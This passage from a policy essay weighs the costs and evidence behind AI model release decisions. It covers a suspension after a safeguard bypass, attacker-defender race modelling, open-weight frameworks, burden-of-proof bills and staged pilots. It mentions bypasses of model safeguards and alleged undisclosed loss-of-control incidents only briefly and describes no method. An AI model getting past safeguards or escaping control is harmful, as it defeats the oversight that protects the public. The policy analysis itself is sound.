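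The new classifier caused more false alarms in ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the restored model refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks. Users were therefore worse off both during the suspension and after it, when the product was more cautious.

We can estimate the first cost for Model X. Suppose it went offline for 19 days and its 100,000 users switched to a rival that saved each of them half an hour less per week. They would lose about 136,000 hours, worth $5.4 million. If each break-in costs $1 million, the suspension would have to prevent at least six to justify that cost, and it would prevent none if criminals could get the same help from other models.

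The order also made security work harder, because defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks even though the reported bypass concerned Fable 5. Defenders could still use Anthropic's other models.

A short suspension can be reasonable while officials find out how serious a problem is, because they can reverse it. But this suspension affected far more people than those the government was worried about, and the government gave too little detail for outsiders to judge its reasons. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set by law, which several bills now before Congress would try to provide.

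Anthropic also proposed a scale for judging future bypasses and is drafting it with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. It scores how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The first score covers the argument Anthropic made in June, and the second addresses the question its comparison left open. The scale doesn't measure what users lose when a company responds to a bypass.

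### A model in which defenders go first

*The Oracle's Gambit* makes a theoretical case for the April decision. It models a release as a race between defenders and attackers over software flaws. Each week, a defender can try to find a flaw, write a patch, test it or send it out. An attacker can try to find the flaw, write an exploit or use one, and can also study a finished patch to learn what it repairs. After a patch goes out, users take nine weeks to install it everywhere.

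The laboratory moves first, by choosing how many weeks defenders have the new model before attackers do. It wants to limit the damage, but it also loses something with each week of delay. The researchers work backwards from the last week to find each side's best moves, then pick the delay with the best overall result.

The paper puts the chance of finding a flaw in a given week at 31 per cent with Mythos Preview, compared with 22 per cent with the older Opus 4.6. The weekly chance is 26 per cent compared with 14 for writing an exploit, 31 compared with 24 for writing a patch, and 37 compared with 29 for testing the patch. A step with a 25 per cent weekly chance takes four weeks on average, so adding up the average times for each side's steps gives a rough estimate of whether an attacker or a defender would finish first on a single flaw.

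| Release | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender sends out a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only defenders get it | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Nobody gets it | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |

Defenders get ahead of attackers only when they alone have the new model. A public release speeds up both sides, but it helps the attacker more because the defender has more steps to complete. In the full calculation with two flaws, the best delay before public release is 24 weeks, and the attacker strikes about a fifth less often than after an immediate release. With one flaw, the best delay is 12 weeks. Anthropic waited nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, though Fable 5's safeguards mean its release differs from the unrestricted release in the paper.

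The result depends on attackers staying one generation behind for the whole delay, which may not be realistic. Axios reported in April that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model, also for limited access. *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026), a summary by the consultancy SingerLewak, also mentions reports that someone gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through an outside supplier. If attackers obtain the model in the first week, the race looks like the top row of the table.

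The chances are estimates by GPT-5.1, a language model. The researchers had it play five roles, such as malware specialist and compliance officer, and turn benchmark scores into weekly chances in each role. They then ran trials that varied the estimates to reflect the differences between the five roles. Early access remained the best choice in 95 per cent of the trials for Mythos Preview. But because one model played all five roles, they could share a mistake that the trials would not reveal.

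The paper assumes that a better model helps defenders write and test patches faster, and finds that these two steps matter most to the outcome. The Glasswing figures suggest that this assumption is probably wrong, because maintainers have been the bottleneck in practice. If Mythos Preview helps defenders find flaws sooner but leaves patching as slow as before, they need about 11.8 weeks and the attacker needs 11.7, so the defenders lose their head start. Paying people to check and repair flaws may therefore help as much as early access. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)).

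The paper also treats defenders as one group whose members all get the model at the same time and can see the attacker's progress. It reduces everything that ordinary users lose during a delay to a single weekly figure, for which the researchers had no data. They tried a range of values and found that the best delay gets shorter as the weekly loss rises. If the loss were high enough, immediate release would be best.

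Anthropic has since tried an option the paper doesn't cover. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and see the results without using the model directly (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026). This reaches more defenders and gives a criminal customer less than direct access would, but a list of flaws is still useful to anyone who can submit someone else's code.

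### Open weights, where nobody can undo the decision

None of the remedies from June, from suspension to a better classifier, would work for an open-weight model.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. That was defensible for the models of 2024, but such monitoring can only guide later releases.

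The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, recommends that developers do more to manage risk before release. The social enterprise Concordia AI wrote it with Z.AI, which develops open-weight models and so has a stake in the rules. They advise developers to test the most dangerous version of a model that someone could make by training it further, and to act at a lower level of ability than they would for a model available only through an API.

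The framework then sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, in line with the framework's advice for yellow models. Security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access through an API, and finally it published the weights.

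The framework lists outside scrutiny, research, local control of data and stronger defences as benefits of openness. Developers are supposed to weigh the added benefit against the added risk, but the framework gives no method for doing so and notes that different developers will reach different answers about the same model. It is therefore useful as a checklist, but a developer keen to publish a model could probably satisfy it.

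Developers can permanently reduce the risk by removing dangerous material from the data before training. The framework describes this as one of the most durable defences available, because users can't easily restore knowledge that a model never had. But they can still supply the missing information when they use the model.

Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

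Filtering lowered the model's score from 90.5 to 81 per cent, which doubled its failure rate but kept about five-sixths of the improvement over its predecessor. Anyone who thought a model scoring 90.5 per cent was too dangerous to publish would need a reason to think one scoring 81 per cent was safe. Scores on a fixed test don't show whether the lost 9.5 points include the skills that matter most in real attacks.

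It doesn't show what defenders lost, either. Studies cited in the framework found that filtering did not harm performance on unrelated tasks, but defence is closely related to attack. A defender may need to write an exploit to prove a flaw is real or to check a patch works. Other defensive jobs, such as reading logs or suggesting safer code, probably depend less on the removed material.

Moonshot could measure how much defenders lose by giving the filtered and unfiltered versions the same 200 faulty programs and counting correct repairs. If the filtered version repaired 158 and the other 160, defenders would have lost little. If it repaired only 110, they would have lost nearly a third of the benefit for a modest fall in hacking ability. Without such a test, the size of the loss is unknown, because the 9.5 points measure only the fall in hacking ability.

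The weights became public on 4 November, 12 days after the launch, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Even if defenders had been the only users during those 12 days, the period would still have been far shorter than the 12 to 24 weeks that *The Oracle's Gambit* recommends for Mythos Preview.

### How developers' frameworks treat benefits and marginal risk

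The large American developers have each written a policy for dangerous AI abilities. According to *The Oracle's Gambit*, the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind determine whether to release a model or add safeguards, but not when each group of users should get it. The policies also differ in how they compare a model with existing tools.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) concentrates on severe harms that are "net new", meaning that people could not cause them with existing tools. It also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must then announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

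Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) tests whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which is similar to Google DeepMind's threshold of additional expected harm. Meta also considers benefits when deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took competitors into account differently in February 2026, when it dropped the company's promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one careful developer might not make the world safer if others carried on.

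None of these policies specifies how much benefit would justify a given risk of catastrophe. Some people will think that is right, because a company that profits from a release shouldn't decide how many deaths to accept for its customers' convenience. But a developer that never states the benefits can't show that a safeguard, such as Anthropic's larger safety margin, justifies the burden it places on users.

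Comparing each release with what is already available also lets open-weight models affect decisions about later releases. Anthropic could defend Fable 5 in June by pointing to the abilities of other models. Now that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, every later developer can count its hacking capabilities as part of the existing risk, and no regulator can remove them from the comparison.

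## How much evidence each side should have to show

Suppose Model X brings its users $37.5 million a year after all the deductions, and nobody knows whether its release would lead to 10 extra break-ins a year or 1,000, each costing $1 million. About 38 extra break-ins a year would cancel the benefit, but neither the developer nor the government can prove whether there would be fewer or more than that. With the same evidence, Model X stays off the market if the law makes the developer prove that the model does more good than harm, and goes on sale if the law makes the government prove the opposite.

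The burden of proof determines which side loses when neither can prove its case. It matters little when the evidence is strong, because the same side wins whichever side bears the burden. But the evidence on rare and severe AI harms is usually thin, so the burden of proof can determine whether a model is released.

### Two American proposals

Two proposals from late 2026 put the burden on opposite sides. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would evaluate the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system.

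Anthropic had been circulating a different bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. That bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). If officials had a worrying test result but couldn't meet that standard, the developer could release the model anyway.

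Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to be licensed, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough", but did not address who should have to prove what.

The best argument for making developers prove their case is that they have most of the evidence and can pay for more studies. Drug companies carry the burden of proof before a medicine goes on sale, partly for the same reason. But a general-purpose model has too many uses to test them all, and no number of failed attacks can prove that nobody will ever get past its safeguards. An approval system therefore needs to state how much evidence is enough, or a cautious official can always ask for one more test. Officials have reason to be cautious, because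 the public will blame them for approving a model that later causes a disaster but will rarely know what it lost when they delayed a useful one.

A different advantage of a court hearing is that officials must explain their evidence to someone independent. When the government forced the suspension of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic said that the order gave no details of the concern. But requiring harm to be "imminent" could prevent action against a serious risk. Suppose experts agree that a model has a 10 per cent chance of helping someone start an epidemic within five years, and that the epidemic would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, but a judge could reasonably find that nothing is imminent. The hearing would also take time, and if the developer had already published the weights, winning the case would achieve little.

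Lawmakers may struggle to define such terms. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a "critical" one (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

Deadlines can also shift the burden of proof without anyone saying so. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a proposal under which CAISI, the government's testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release, but developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The Institute concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. If CAISI could finish six of every ten evaluations in time, the other four models could be released without one. If developers had to wait instead, those four models would be delayed, including any that were harmless. Cutting CAISI's budget would make the first system more permissive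 and the second more restrictive, even if the law stayed the same.

Other bills fall between the two proposals. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators wanted to combine a power to block models with a duty of care. A duty of care generally asks whether a company took reasonable precautions, which is easier to judge than whether a disaster was coming. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would almost immediately let the Commerce Secretary order emergency halts, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a release that looked dangerous, but developers would not have to meet the new standards.

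### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Few people in this debate would say that they oppose evidence. They disagree about what governments should do before it arrives.

One side wants rules only where someone has demonstrated a marginal risk. Its supporters can point out that people can imagine far more harms than occur, and that a rule against an imaginary harm still costs money and delays useful products. Bengio and colleagues warn that rules made too early can also be hard to remove.

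A bill can include this standard in its definitions. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, excluded information already publicly accessible in a similar form from its definition of risk. This exclusion is reasonable for a model that repeats a textbook. But in Zhang and colleagues' study of biology problems, both groups of novices had the internet, and those who also had AI were more than three times as accurate as those who didn't. Public information can be of little use to someone who can't find or understand it, so much would depend on how regulators read "similar form".

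The other side replies that this standard favours inaction, because evidence of harm is slow and expensive to gather, and companies hold some of it. Active Site's laboratory trial, for example, took more than a year, and the models it tested were soon out of date. In a letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups complain that companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". If regulators must prove harm before they can demand information, a company can postpone regulation by keeping its records private.

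This is the central argument of Casper and colleagues' 2025 paper. They argue that the first aim of evidence-based policy should be to help people identify and study the risks, and they propose 15 regulatory goals for doing so. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) similarly argues that policy should help generate scientific evidence as well as follow it. Bommasani and others, several of whom also wrote the California report, published the article in *Science*.

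The California report also takes a broad view of what counts as evidence. Bommasani and colleagues explain that fields with stronger scientific foundations, such as medicine, have often prioritised randomised trials. Because the science of testing AI is immature, the report would also use modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and staged attacks. This answers the claim that regulators have no evidence until someone gets hurt. It doesn't settle how much weight a simulation deserves against a randomised trial, and people could still choose whichever kind of evidence suits them.

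The two sides could agree on more than they seem to if they separated two legal duties: the burden of production, which is supplying evidence, and the burden of persuasion, which is convincing the person who decides. A law could make developers hand over test results, incident records and usage figures while still requiring the government to show that a model is too dangerous. A company would then find it harder to win by staying silent, but it wouldn't have to prove that its product could never hurt anyone.

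California has moved in this direction. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, although he wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. A year later the state passed SB 53, which focuses on transparency. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that how California implements the law will matter well beyond the state.

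ARI and its allies think transparency is not enough without binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. They are right that disclosure alone doesn't stop a dangerous release. But when the government has the burden of proof, disclosure can still change the outcome by giving officials the evidence they need to make a case.

Wherever the burden of proof falls, developers also have a reason to distort the research. If the government has to prove harm, a company benefits from not looking for it, and if the company has to prove safety, it benefits from running studies too small to detect harm. A regulator that accepts null results as proof of safety should therefore require studies to have a minimum statistical power or to rule out added harm above a set limit.

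### What a limited release is worth

Developers and governments don't always have to choose between a full release and a ban. Suppose a model would bring a benefit of 20 units but has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case releasing it would also cause a loss of 100. A full release is worth 10 on average, the benefit of 20 minus an expected loss of 10, while a ban is worth 0.

Now suppose the developer first gives the model to a small group of users. This pilot delays the full release, which reduces the benefit by 3, and it exposes society to 5 per cent of the possible loss. If the pilot always reveals a danger, there are two possible outcomes:

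- The model is safe, with a chance of 90 per cent. The developer releases it and society gains 17.
- The model is dangerous, with a chance of 10 per cent. The pilot causes a loss of 5 and the developer withdraws the model.

The average is 0.9 × 17 − 0.1 × 5 = 14.8, so the pilot is worth 4.8 more than an immediate release. It is also the best choice for people with very different views of the risk.

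| Chance that the model is dangerous | Full release | Pilot first | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 16.6 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 14.8 | 0 |
| 30% | −10 | 10.4 | 0 |
| 80% | −60 | −0.6 | 0 |

A pilot is the best choice for anyone who puts the chance between about 4 and 77 per cent. A developer who puts it at 5 per cent and a regulator who puts it at 50 per cent could therefore agree to run one without settling their disagreement.

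The gain shrinks if the pilot can miss the danger. If it detects only half of dangerous models, its value falls from 14.8 to 10.9. Below a detection rate of about 38 per cent, the developer would do better to release the model straight away, because the benefit lost to delay exceeds the harm the pilot prevents.

Rare harms are the hardest to detect. Suppose the loss of 100 would come from 20 separate accidents, each accounting for 5. A pilot covering a twentieth of the uses has about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one accident, and is worth about 12. If a single disaster would cause the whole loss, the pilot has only a 5 per cent chance of including it, and is worth about 7. A pilot is therefore a good way to find out whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but not whether someone will use it to start an epidemic. Staged attacks and uplift trials can test for that danger without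 waiting for it to happen.

The gain also disappears if the developer can't undo the release. If the pilot users can download the weights and share them, the pilot exposes society to the whole loss instead of 5 per cent of it. Its value is then 17 minus 10, or 7, which is worse than releasing the model to everyone at once. A developer can avoid this by running the pilot through an API and publishing the weights afterwards. But the developer would then learn only how people use the model with its safeguards on, not what they would do after removing them.

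### An economic model of the two-stage rule

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, derive a similar rule mathematically. In their model, one developer can offer an AI product to identical households over two periods. Each user benefits, but each extra user may harm everyone else by an unknown amount. The developer is at least as optimistic about this harm as society is. Neither can persuade the other, and the regulator can't observe exactly what the developer believes.

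In the first stage, the regulator compares the value one more user would get from the product with the harm that user is expected to cause. If the value is at least as large, the developer may release the product to everyone. If it is smaller, the developer may only test it on a limited number of people. In the second stage, the regulator looks at the results and either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

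The model also gives the best size for the test. If N is the population and K is the number of testers that guarantees an answer, then:

testers ÷ K = (a × R × N ÷ K)^(1 ÷ (1 − a)), up to a maximum of 1

R is the expected gain per person from learning the answer, divided by the expected loss per tester. The chance of learning the answer is (testers ÷ K)^a, where a is between 0 and 1. The lower a is, the more likely a small test is to give the answer.

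For example, suppose the product is worth $10 to each user in a population of one million, and the regulator expects each user to cause $14 of harm to others. Each tester then costs society $4 on average. There is a 10 per cent chance that a test would show the product to have a net benefit of $4 per person, so learning the answer is worth 40 cents per person, and R is 0.1. If K is 100,000 and a is 0.5, the best test has 25,000 people. It costs $100,000 on average and has a 50 per cent chance of giving an answer, so the expected gain is $200,000 before subtracting that cost.

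Economists often prefer taxing a harm to limiting the activity that causes it. Guerreiro and colleagues find that such taxes generally fail here because the developer and the regulator disagree about how much harm to expect. Suppose the developer must pay for all the damage its product causes. If it expects $6 of damage per user, it will sell a product worth $10 to each user, even though the regulator expects $14 of damage. The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, but it would need to know how optimistic the developer was to set the right amount, and the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be worried. Companies also can't pay for damage that far exceeds their assets, so liability for a catastrophe may not deter them.

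The result depends on several assumptions that may not hold for AI. The model evaluates every outcome using the regulator's beliefs, so it can't show what happens when those beliefs are wrong. It also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, but a single criminal with access to Model X might do more damage than the 100,000 office workers combined. Finally, it assumes that all testers are equally informative. The paper cites Project Glasswing as a limited release that generates information about risks, but Glasswing's partners were vetted defenders, whose behaviour reveals little about what criminals would do.

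The paper also acknowledges that it leaves out the fixed costs of running a test, which could make some products not worth testing, and that large companies may influence the regulator. Liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is small, and courts can enforce payment for damage. The paper offers this as part of the reason the United States has relied more on lawsuits and the European Union more on testing and bans.

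When a release is irreversible, the model has no testing stage. The regulator allows the product if its expected benefit is at least as large as its expected harm, and forbids it otherwise. The regulator would ban the product in the example, despite the 10 per cent chance that it was worth having. This is a simplification, since it leaves out anything a developer could learn before the irreversible step. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3, for example, left time to learn before the weights came out.

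### Asking both sides the same questions

People can easily demand a controlled trial from the side they distrust and accept a striking anecdote from the other. One remedy is to ask the same five questions of every claim. Here they are applied to the survey of scientists by Google and its partners and to AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Question | AI saves scientists nearly seven hours a week | GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened network |
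|---|---|---|
| Compared with what? | A week without AI, as the scientists imagined it | An older model, which failed, but no human team |
| For whom? | Scientists who reported a net saving | An attacker facing no safeguards and no security team |
| How often? | Every week | In 12 of 12 runs on one network |
| How large? | Seven hours, though the value of the extra work is unknown | Unknown, because the test caused no real damage |
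| Who measured it? | The scientists themselves, for a study by a company that sells AI | A government institute |

Someone who dismisses the break-in because nobody knows how often it would happen outside the test should be equally wary of the seven hours, which nobody measured against a control group. A timed trial would provide better evidence about the seven hours, and a test with active defenders would do the same for the break-in.

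Asking both sides the same questions can still be unfair if one side finds them much harder to answer. A company can measure how often a weekly benefit occurs, but nobody can measure the frequency of an epidemic that has never happened. If a missing answer counts as zero, the benefit will always outweigh the rare harm, so the decision-maker should do a break-even analysis instead.

### When to ask more of one side

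Asking the same questions doesn't mean requiring the same confidence in the answers. The confidence needed should depend on what each mistake would cost.

Suppose a developer could find out whether a model is dangerous by waiting three months. If the model is safe, waiting loses 3 units of benefit. If it is dangerous and the developer has already published its weights, the harm is 100 units. Publishing now makes sense only if the developer is at least about 97 per cent sure that the model is safe. If the developer instead released the model through an API and could withdraw it after 5 units of harm, it would need to be only about 63 per cent sure. The same evidence could therefore justify releasing the model through an API but not publishing its weights.

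A common objection to unequal standards is that bans can also do irreversible harm. If AI would speed up the discovery of a cancer treatment, patients who die during the delay never benefit from it. When the loss from waiting is 30 instead of 3, the developer should publish if the chance of danger is below about 23 per cent. This is a good reason not to assume that delay is always the safe choice, but it doesn't defeat the argument for unequal standards. The higher standard should apply to whichever choice would do more lasting damage if it were wrong, and sometimes that will be withholding a model.

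Another objection is that anyone can describe an irreversible catastrophe. If a description were enough to shift the burden of proof, opponents could block every release. A law could instead require the government to first produce some evidence, such as a staged attack in which the model showed the dangerous ability. Once it had, a developer who wanted to publish the weights would have to show that the added risk was acceptable. The burden could remain with the government for a release through an API, which the developer could still withdraw.

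Under such a law, a developer could offer Model X through an API while everyone still disagreed about whether to expect 10 break-ins or 1,000, but it would have to report how people used the model and what attacks it detected. To publish the weights, the developer would need evidence that there would probably be fewer than 38 break-ins. A few months with few detected attacks on the API would not be enough if attackers were waiting for a version without safeguards.
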